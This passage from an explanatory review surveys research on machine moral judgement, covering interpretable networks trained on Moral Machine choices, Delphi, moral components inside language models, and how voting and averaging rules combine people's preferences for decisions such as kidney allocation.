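*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) trains a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on Moral Machine choices. It has two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers, while language models usually have billions.

The network receives each dilemma as 46 entries, 23 for each outcome. Each entry represents one type of character or circumstance, such as a male doctor or the crossing signal, using 32 numbers for the type, 16 for the count and 16 for the outcome. If a group has no doctors, its entry for doctors has a count of zero. *Attention heads*, two in each layer, combine information from different entries, so the network can compare the criminals in one group with the children in the other. A final step produces the probability of preferring one outcome. The trained network's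 predictions were not fully consistent when the two groups swapped places, so Goel and colleagues average the predictions for both orders.

They tested the network on 1.7 million dilemmas that each appeared only once in their data, and it correctly predicted 77.1% of the choices. A larger version reached 77.5%, but they preferred the smaller one because it was easier to study. Agrawal and colleagues' final weighted sum reached 76.8% on a different selection of Moral Machine dilemmas, so the transformer, though harder to interpret, doesn't seem much more accurate.

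Nobody can read 104,000 numbers directly, so Goel and colleagues had to analyse the network with separate methods. They generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much the presence of each character changed the probability that the network favoured a group, adjusting for the size of both groups:

| Character | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Baby in a pushchair | +0.11 |
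| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
| Man or woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Old woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

Each figure in this table is an average over many mixed groups, not a weight for one character. The figures might suggest that the network values a cat slightly more than an old woman, but they don't show which it would spare if a car had to hit one of them. Someone would have to test that dilemma separately.

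Goel and colleagues also tried to locate each bias in the network. They scored each attention head by multiplying the variation in its attention by the strength of the correlation between that attention and the bias. On this measure, the bias against criminals is almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals is mostly in the second. This makes some sense, because a single entry is enough to identify a criminal, but the network must combine several entries to recognise a choice between humans and animals. Biases about age and social role appear in both layers. They suggest that designers could reduce the bias against criminals by adjusting one head, but they did not test this, and a correlation does not show that the head causes the bias.

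They did run a causal test on another part of the network. They first derived a weight for each character from the network's preferences, then used these weights to calculate which group a simple weighted sum would favour in each real dilemma. They searched one block of the second layer for neurons that carried this information and found 45 out of 256. The full network agreed with the weighted sum in about 92% of dilemmas, and switching off the 45 neurons lowered that agreement by only 1.2 percentage points.

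Always giving the more common answer would have produced 77.7% agreement, so the 45 neurons account for about 8% of the agreement above that level. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. The 45 neurons therefore have some effect, but they explain little of the network's behaviour. The test also does not directly measure people's judgements, because the weights came from the network.

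The more useful result may be that a sum anyone could work out by hand gives the same answer as the network in 92% of dilemmas.

Explaining a single verdict proved harder. For a choice between three men and three criminals, Goel and colleagues used a method that divides responsibility for the verdict among the input entries. It assigned 27% to the criminals and only 1% to the entry for men on each side. It also assigned 3% each to male and female doctors, although the dilemma included no doctors. A reader cannot tell from the explanation whether the network really uses the empty entries or the method misassigned responsibility. Rudin objected to post-hoc explanations because of this kind of uncertainty.

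### Delphi and the case for learning from examples

Goel and colleagues' network can only judge dilemmas that fit its 23 types of entry, whereas the language model Delphi accepts any short description of an everyday situation. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers, mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built Delphi. They started with a version of Google's T5 model already trained to answer common-sense questions, then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements drawn from four existing datasets.

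The judgements came mostly from educated, white Americans doing paid online tasks. People gave fewer than 1.7 million separate answers, because the researchers generated some entries from others. For example, they took a statement that it is kind to protect other people's feelings, replaced "kind" with "rude", and added the result as a statement to reject.

Delphi gives a verdict and a short phrase. It says "killing a bear" is wrong, but answers "it's okay" if the purpose is to save a child and "it's wrong" if the purpose is to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added details like these, and Delphi's accuracy on them was 16.1 points higher than that of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

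On held-out examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi reached 92.8% accuracy. GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, reached 79.5% without seeing any examples. The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on the same kind of data. The test was also more lenient than predicting which of two patients someone will choose, because crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible. Many of the situations were probably easy too, since training on only 0.1% of the data gave 86.9% accuracy.

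Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall but about 6% for socioeconomic groups, with the strongest bias against poor and homeless people. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore reflect that poor people are often denied their rights, rather than a judgement that they should be. A user who asks Delphi for a moral judgement cannot be sure whether the answer describes how people are treated or how they should be treated.

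Delphi also has limited ability to judge customs in other cultures. It rates eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. And it makes mistakes on strange questions that people rarely get wrong, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

Jiang and colleagues prefer learning from examples to programming in principles, partly because principles conflict, which makes them hard for a machine to apply. For example, when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting loved ones, and neither rule settles which matters more. Jiang and colleagues also argue that learning from many people's verdicts reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. They trace this approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover people's underlying moral principles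 by analysing their judgements of many cases.

The argument about researchers' values is only partly convincing, because somebody must choose the examples. Jiang and colleagues included one dataset to teach Delphi to reject social prejudice. This choice is easy to defend, but it is a moral one, and they accept that such choices are unavoidable.

They also respond to an objection they associate with Talat and colleagues (2022), that morality is too individual and personal for anyone to build into machines systematically. They reply that law, anthropology and psychology reveal important similarities between people's moral systems, so a machine could at least learn what most people agree on. This works for questions such as whether to help a friend spread fake news, but it helps less with the hard choices between kidney patients, on which people disagree. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared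 language models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models reproduced human judgements only when people largely agreed, and that the match worsened as disagreement increased.

Widely shared judgements can also be mistaken, and Rawls later turned to reflective equilibrium, in which principles can overrule judgements. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting Delphi in this spirit. In one, annotators corrected its answers to 78,131 questions, mostly about gender, race or other identities, that users had asked in a public demonstration. Training Delphi on the corrections cut its error rate on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.

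The other was a hybrid system, which works in four steps:

1. It splits a situation such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts and rephrases it in several ways.
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and the rephrasings, along with verdicts from rules based on ten moral principles, such as "do not kill".
3. It discards verdicts to remove contradictions, keeping as many of the others as it can.
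4. It takes a majority vote of those that remain.

The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions that were difficult for Delphi, and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. A user can see which verdicts produced the result and change a rule. But many of those verdicts come from Delphi, and the user can't see how it generated them.

### How closely language models match people

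General-purpose language models pick up moral views from their training without a dedicated dataset of moral judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested how closely these views match people's in 75 versions of language models with 0.27 billion to one trillion parameters. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas written as text.

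Takemoto calculated each model's average marginal component effect (AMCE) for the nine factors in the original experiment, then measured how far these were from the human values:

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Here m₁ is the model's AMCE for the first factor and h₁ is the human one. Larger models were closer to people. The distance was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, and the reasoning helped small models most.

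Model size accounted for only about half of the variation in the distances. Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of commercial models' sizes. Nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the trend may not hold for the much more capable ones released since.

A smaller distance does not necessarily mean better judgement, because the target is the average response of Moral Machine visitors, which includes their prejudices. The distance also depends on how consistently a model favours one side. A model that always spared the young would generally agree with the majority, but its AMCE for youth would be 1.00, which is 0.51 above the human value of 0.49.

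*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in 32 openly available models. Each model had to answer "1" or "2", and a larger gap between the probabilities it assigned to the two answers meant higher confidence. Confidence varied more between models than between types of dilemma. Most of Google's Gemma models were very confident across dilemma types, while Meta's Llama models tended to be less so.

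Moral Machine visitors strongly favoured saving more lives but were divided over whether the car should swerve, while most models were about equally confident on both questions. A user therefore cannot infer from a model's confidence that most people would find a question easy.

Earlier papers had reported signs of this problem. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) reported that most models were uncertain about ambiguous dilemmas, but that most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's were confident. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reported that language models also hesitate less than people when choosing which patient should get a kidney.

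Kwon and colleagues then added uncertainty by randomly switching off some attention connections while the models answered. At a rate of 10%, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human averages and seven moved further away. The distance for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.70 to 0.55. Kwon and colleagues suggest that reducing models' confidence this way could bring them closer to human preferences.

Their own measurements suggest another explanation. On average, the models' uncertainty about individual dilemmas hardly changed, but the uncertainty of their answers taken together increased. This second measure is highest when a model chooses "1" and "2" equally often over all the dilemmas. The random disruption may have weakened a tendency to favour one label regardless of what it stood for, which would make a model's choices more like people's without making it less certain about hard cases.

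### Looking for moral components

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which it updates layer by layer. It predicts the next word from the final hidden state. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words. In "Mocking a crying child is morally", for example, heads must carry information about "mocking" to the end of the sentence before the model can continue with "wrong".

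Hidden states are hard to read because many patterns overlap in them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers call these patterns features too, but they don't choose them in advance as they would for a kidney survey. They have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

An attention head or autoencoder feature that is active whenever a model completes that sentence might respond to moral content, to any judgement of conduct (including whether something is rude or unwise), or only to the word "morally". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 openly available models to find out which.

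The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that were nearly identical, except that one described a better act or situation than the other. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or the use of evidence. Another group describes good or bad things without evaluating anyone's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers gave the models each pair with and without the word "morally".

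To measure what a head does, Liga and colleagues gave a model the worse phrase but replaced that head's output with the output it had produced for the better phrase. If the model's answer moved towards approval, the head had carried some of the difference between the phrases. They repeated this for every head and calculated each one's share of the total effect. They then focused on the ten heads in each model that had looked most specific to morality in an earlier search using other pairs of phrases.

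These heads were not specifically moral, because their share of the effect was not clearly larger for moral pairs than for pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. In prompts without "morally", the heads had the same share even when something good or bad happened to a person and there was no conduct to judge.

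These heads still contribute to the models' moral judgements. Removing them weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. Liga and colleagues also tested the models on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an established set of moral test questions. Removing the heads eliminated 37–39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1–3%.

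Most of the autoencoder features that seemed moral were responding to the wording. In one small Llama model, 91 such features had an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally". When Liga and colleagues changed that word to "typically", the average fell to 0.007. On neutral prompts, the average rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they put "morally" at the end.

The models can nevertheless tell moral questions from others. When Liga and colleagues asked what kind of matter a phrase was about, the models favoured the annotators' category 81–92% of the time. This information has only a small effect on the verdict, since removing or replacing it weakened moral preferences by 2–11% in seven of the eight smaller models.

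The study also shows that researchers can easily mislabel components as "moral". In the same small model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones, but the neutral pairs also differed in their wording and available answers. When Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs with identically worded pairs about other standards, the average effect was almost the same.

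Their prompts were short phrases, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. Much larger models, or models that reason at length, may work differently.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, report a more exploratory audit of one model. They gave it 54 moral prompts and used a tool that lists active neurons with AI-generated descriptions. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, and these ranked higher on trolley problems than on other prompts. The 5% figure does not measure how much ethics contributes to the model's verdicts, because Dasdan and colleagues did not change any neurons to see whether the answers changed. They make no claim about what caused the answers. Neurons without an ethical label may contribute much to the verdicts, and a label may reflect a word in the prompt, as with Liga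 and colleagues' features.

### What an auditor could certify

An auditor may want to know whether a system counts homelessness against people. In a weighted sum with a feature for homelessness, the auditor can read that feature's weight, which applies to every case the model judges. If the weighted sum has no such feature, the auditor can check its other features for substitutes such as postal codes.

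For Goel and colleagues' network, the best available answer is an average effect of −0.04 in artificial dilemmas, and the effect in a particular case could be quite different. With a language model, the auditor could add homelessness to a description and see whether the verdict changes. This test is sensible, but it doesn't involve looking inside the model and covers only the descriptions the auditor thinks to try.

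Examining a model's internals is most informative when researchers change a component and observe the result. They can then confirm that the component affects the verdicts on the prompts they tested, and they can also discover side effects. For example, suppressing Liga and colleagues' ten attention heads to change a model's moral verdicts would also weaken its judgements about prudence and evidence.

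They cannot use this method to show that nothing else matters. Removing the ten heads left at least three quarters of the models' preference for the better phrase, and removing the small transformer's 45 neurons left nearly all of its agreement with the weighted sum. A bias could remain in the parts that nobody has examined. That possibility is a good reason to let a readable model make the prediction when a short list of features can describe the options, as in a kidney survey. The case for using language models is stronger when nobody can list the relevant features in advance, as when people ask for ethical advice, but users then have to rely mostly on tests of the answers.

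## What people share, and how many judgements become one rule

A hospital that adopts a readable model still has to decide whose judgements to build into it. That decision hardly matters if people mostly agree, because any sensible way of combining their answers gives much the same rule, but when they disagree, the method can determine which patient gets a kidney.

### What Moral Machine visitors agreed on

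The largest body of evidence on agreement comes from the Moral Machine. Its visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues estimated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.49 for youth and larger effects for the other two, so visitors spared the favoured group in each contrast about three quarters of the time or more.

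The other six preferences were weaker. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists them in decreasing order of strength: sparing people who cross legally, people of high social status, people of a healthy weight, women, and pedestrians, and keeping the car on course. Awad and colleagues consider the last two preferences too weak to be fully relevant to policy.

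Visitors' backgrounds made little difference to their judgements. Of the 492,921 people who filled in a survey about themselves, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious people all favoured the same choices on average. None of the six personal characteristics that Awad and colleagues examined changed the strength of any preference by as much as 0.1. For example, the preference for sparing women was 0.06 weaker among men than among women.

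Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, calculated nine AMCEs for each, and grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership

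The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. Only the preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

Some differences were related to conditions in visitors' countries. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally.

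The clusters differ mainly in how strong their preferences are, but that strength determines the judgement when preferences conflict, as when a child crosses on a red light.

### How far the sample supports a claim about humanity

Awad and colleagues accept that their self-selected visitors, who were mostly young, male and college-educated, may not represent any country. They reply that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult, and testing nine factors in each one close to impossible. They also point out that the clusters match cultural groupings other researchers had already found, and that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49.

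This is good evidence that the answers contain information about countries, since random clicking would not reproduce a cultural map. It is weaker evidence that the size of each preference is right. If the site attracted the same unusual kind of person everywhere, every country's figures would be wrong in the same direction and the map would look much the same. The small effects of age, gender and education make this less likely, but surveying visitors can't show how they differ from people who would never play the game.

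Awad and colleagues also argue that their visitors are close to the "Internet-connected, tech-savvy population" likely to use self-driving cars first. This defence is reasonable if a manufacturer wants to predict how early customers will react, but less convincing if a government wants a rule for everybody, because the cars also endanger pedestrians who have no interest in owning one.

Even a perfectly representative sample would not answer Bigman and Gray's objection to forced choices, since its members would have faced the same choices. The data support only the claim that when visitors from many countries had to choose, they tended to lean the same way, most strongly towards saving humans and saving more lives. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word, and they hope that governments will hold more inclusive consultations.

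### Averaging people's weights

Even when people strongly prefer one option on average, a minority may always choose the other. Researchers can model each person separately before combining their views, so that these differences are not lost at the start.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. Their method has four steps:

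1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of options.
2. Fit a weighted sum to each voter's answers.
3. Average all the voters' weights to produce one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to work out how voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to the rankings.

The third step happens in advance because there is no time to run a million models when a car is about to crash. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system only for cases where the car cannot avoid harm and the law does not determine what it should do.

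In an invented example, three voters must choose between two kidney patients. Patient X would gain 20 years of life and has no dependents, while Patient Y would gain 10 years and has two dependents.

| Voter | Weight per decade | Weight per dependent | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
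| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Two of the three voters score X higher, but the summary model favours Y because the third voter's preference is so strong. This could be an advantage, since a majority vote ignores how much people care. But the size of the weights also reflects how consistently each person judges, so averaging may give consistent people more influence than inconsistent people, even if both care equally.

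Somebody must still choose a voting rule, and different rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that within their summary model the choice makes no difference. The option with the highest average score wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that meets three conditions:

- it counts all voters equally
- it treats all options equally
- it never makes an option worse off when voters move it up their rankings

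Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The proof also relies on random utility theory. The random parts of the utilities must be independent, equally spread, and follow one of two standard distributions, one of which gives the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs. Under these assumptions, if A has a higher score than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule that meets the three conditions will therefore not choose B without also choosing A.

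But the guarantee covers only an imaginary electorate whose rankings come from the summary model. To see how often averaging changes the outcome, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with those made by a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

It is less certain that the individual models describe the voters. Each voter gave only about 14 answers, and each model had 23 features. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 answers per voter produced the right winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model reduces it. They also expect much of the error to cancel out when they combine the models. Random errors should cancel, but averaging will not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

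### When removing a loser changes the winner

The guarantee can fail when real people fall into distinct camps. Suppose three people rank three patients A, B, C, from best to worst, and two people rank them B, C, A. Patient A beats both B and C by three votes to two.

*Borda count* is a voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0:

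| Patient | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Borda count chooses B, although a majority prefers A. There is a case for this result, because everyone ranks B first or second, whereas two people put A last. But suppose C drops out, perhaps because C is too ill for surgery. With two patients left, a first place is worth 1 point, so A gets 3 points, B gets 2, and A gets the kidney. This change is harder to defend, because nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

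Noothigattu and colleagues give a similar example with five options. They call a method stable if removing losing options never changes the winner, and prove that Borda count is stable when the rankings come from their summary model. That model makes one patient better overall and treats disagreement as random variation around that. The five people's rankings could not have come from such a model, because these people disagree systematically. Nobody ranks the patients B, A, C, which is the majority's ranking with A and B swapped, or A, C, B, which is the minority's ranking with the same swap.

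### Fitting one model to people who differ

Researchers can pool everyone's answers and fit a single Bradley–Terry model without explicitly choosing a voting rule, as Freedman and colleagues did in their kidney survey. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this implicitly uses Borda count.

They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data, such as the identity, income or mood of the person answering. When hidden context varies, the fitted scores rank the options by their average chance of winning a comparison. In the example above, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, and C averages 20%. These averages are the Borda points divided by 10.

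This happens because maximum likelihood adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with more wins must therefore get a higher score, whichever opponents it beat. For the five people, the fitted model predicts that B will beat A about 58% of the time, but A actually beats B 60% of the time. More data would not correct the error, because the model has only one score per patient and cannot represent two camps.

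The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn with equal frequency and a model that can give each option any score. Freedman and colleagues' survey came close to meeting these conditions, because every participant judged every pair and each of the eight patients had a separate score. A model that calculates scores from a few features has less freedom in the scores it can give, so its order may differ from the Borda order.

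Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the fitted scores rank options by average utility as well as by Borda count. Borda count can give a bad answer when some people care far more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot for school students on its customers' comparisons of answers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

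As an invented example, suppose the information raises utility by 10 for one student in five and lowers it by 1 for each of the others. Including it then raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of students prefer an answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. They add that favouring people with extreme preferences can also be dangerous, so average utility is not necessarily the better target.

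People can also exploit Borda count. If the three supporters of A claimed to rank B last, the points would be 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so A would win. A surgeon who knew how a hospital combined answers could misrepresent their second choice in the same way.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more broadly that every method of training a model on people's preferences implicitly contains a rule for making collective decisions. Researchers who fit one model to everyone should therefore either justify using Borda count or change their method.

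Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, in which some people judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. When they fitted a separate model to each set of comparisons, the answers themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. The figure fell to 53% when they mixed the sets without recording which was which. In a kidney survey, a hospital could take a wide range of scores for a patient as a sign that people disagree about that patient, but it would still have to decide which side to take.

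### What averaging does to minorities

How much a minority's view should count depends partly on the purpose of combining views. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) aims for decisions as close as possible to an "approximate" ethical truth. With that aim, an unusual view may be an error that averaging should remove. If the purpose is a fair compromise between people who must live under the same rule, the minority has a claim to some influence.

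Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculate how much influence a minority gets when designers average people's weights. They assume that members of the majority agree with one another, as do members of the minority, and that everyone reports their weights honestly. They also assume that both groups' weights have the same overall size and that the options vary equally in every direction. They then look only at the choices on which the groups disagree.

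Suppose 70% of people care only about years of life gained and 30% care only about dependents. The average weights are 0.7 for years and 0.3 for dependents. When one patient would gain more years and the other has more dependents, the average favours the minority's choice only if the advantage in dependents is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times the advantage in years. This happens in 26% of such disputes, which is less than the minority's 30% share of the population.

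The general formula treats each group's weights as an arrow. If φ is the angle between the two groups' arrows and α is the minority's share of the population, the angle β between the majority's arrow and the average one is given by:

tan β = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins a share β / φ of the disputes. In the example, φ is 90° and β is 23.2°, which gives 26%. Applying the formula to other cases gives these results:

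| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 20% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| 50% | 16% | 26% | 37% |
| 67% | 12% | 21% | 34% |
| 83% | 6% | 13% | 26% |

Averaging hurts minorities most when they disagree most with the majority. If the groups disagree on a third of choices, each wins disputes nearly in proportion to its size. If they disagree on five sixths, a minority of 30% wins only 13% of the disputes.

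Dishonest reporting makes things worse. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true weights. In the example, the majority could claim a weight of about 0.90 on years and −0.43 on dependents, as if having dependents should count against a patient. After averaging, the weight on dependents would be zero. An outcome is stable if neither group could gain by changing only its own report. Whenever a stable outcome exists, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no stable outcome exists.

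Moral Machine visitors had little reason to lie, because their answers would not control any real cars. The risk of lying would be greater if a hospital announced that it would use people's answers to allocate organs. Even then, people who wanted to skew the result would need to know roughly what others thought and how to shift the average through their answers, because survey respondents give choices rather than weights.

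The alternatives to averaging people's weights also have problems. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest, as it would with a majority vote on each case. Picking one person at random and following that person's weights also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives a 30% minority its way in 30% of disputes on average. But Feffer and colleagues report that economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person chosen.

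Averaging therefore treats minorities better than majority voting does, but worse than proportionality would require. But proportionality is not obviously the right standard. If 30% of people wanted to count patients' race against them, few would think that their view should prevail in 30% of disputes. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile conflicting values, and recommend giving people ways to discuss their disagreements as well as vote on them.

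### Keeping several sets of weights

An average can also describe nobody. Suppose half of a survey's participants give each daily drink a weight of −0.6 and the other half ignore drinking. The average weight is −0.3, which neither half holds. A *mixture model* keeps both sets of weights and estimates what share of people each one describes:

P(A over B) = s₁P₁(A over B) + s₂P₂(A over B) + …

Here s₁ is the first group's share of the population and P₁ is the probability that its members choose A. If two patients are identical except that one had four drinks a day and the other had none, about 8% of the first group and 50% of the second would choose the drinker, or 29% overall. Someone reading the model would see that half the participants don't care about drinking and the other half care a lot.

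Researchers can fit these groups without knowing in advance who belongs to which. A common procedure starts with a guess at each group's weights and calculates how well each set explains each person's answers. It then refits each set, giving more influence to the people whose answers it explains best, and repeats these steps until the weights barely change. The researchers must choose the number of groups, and the results may divide a continuous range of opinion into types that don't exist.

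Mixtures can nevertheless fit much better than a single set of weights. In Smeele and colleagues' survey about insurance premiums and deaths, modelling respondents as three groups improved the fit far more than adding a penalty for taboo trades. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing their single summary model with a small mixture, but note that their guarantee would no longer apply. A mixture can represent the two camps in the Borda example, so the choice of voting rule matters again.

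Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, designed a related model for humanitarian aid, partly in response to Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem. He argues that a single model fitted to people from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. AllotNet has eight sets of weights for scoring possible recipients on seven ethical criteria and some other features. A small neural network, called a gate, looks at details such as a participant's country, language and response times, and decides how much each set should count for that person:

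person's weights = g₁B₁ + g₂B₂ + … + g₈B₈

B₁ is the first set of weights and g₁ is its share for this person. Anyone can read the eight sets, which contain 120 numbers in total. But the gate blends the sets before the model predicts a choice, so if it divides a person equally between two opposed groups, the model uses the average of the two groups' weights. AllotNet also adds a small correction from another neural network, which is harder to read.

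Nowak tested the model on about 98 million choices by synthetic people. He had divided them into eight hidden groups and set their weights before training. The model ranked the seven criteria correctly by importance. It scored 0.67 at sorting people into groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It passed all 16 tests Nowak had chosen in advance, though he acknowledges that two of them were weaker than their titles suggest.

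This test favoured the model because the synthetic people also chose by adding up weighted criteria, with some random variation. It shows that the program can recover answers planted in the kind of data it was built for, but provides no evidence about what real people think. Nowak has not trained the model on any real choices. His survey had recorded only 46 sessions by 12 people, all internal tests, and he expects the full study to collect far less data than the synthetic one.

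The work is a single-author preprint. Nowak is withholding the names of the criteria until 2030 to avoid influencing participants, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the criteria are the right ones. The survey is self-funded, and its ethics application lists the intention to train a model for allocating aid as a conflict of interest.

Even if the model recovered real groups, an aid agency with one budget could not follow eight sets of weights at once. AllotNet ranks households using a single weight for each criterion, and in Nowak's design a person sets those weights.

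## Allocating organs, food and aid

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, computer programs match patients and donors in kidney exchanges because a person could not search all the possible matches. A program needs priorities when it cannot help everyone. In 2020, a committee set these priorities for the American national exchange, using methods that Freedman and colleagues considered opaque and ad hoc. They instead learned priorities from people's judgements and simulated what would happen to patients.

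### Choosing what may count

Each of the 100 people in their first survey named four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. After discarding attributes that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility, the researchers counted these answers:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health linked to behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
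| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the three factors with the most support because support fell sharply after that. This left out dependents, although over three times as many people wanted to count them as wanted to ignore them. In later kidney surveys that included dependents, some participants gave them great importance.

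The counts also depend on the survey's wording. Its instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to name it. And people could list only the factors that came to mind. Freedman and colleagues suggest that 30 participants might have accepted criminal records as a factor if asked directly, but few people think of crime when the subject is health policy.

The researchers fitted two Bradley–Terry models to the second survey, in which 289 people compared eight patients. One has a separate score for each patient, and the other calculates the scores from three weights:

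| Patient | Separate score | Score from three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
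| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Freedman and colleagues match the numbers in the last column to different patients, apparently by mistake. When weights are added, the score for a patient with two disadvantages should be the product of the scores for each disadvantage alone, so past cancer (0.291) and heavy drinking (0.132) together should give 0.038. Unlike the printed order, the order above follows this rule, and it agrees with the separate scores.

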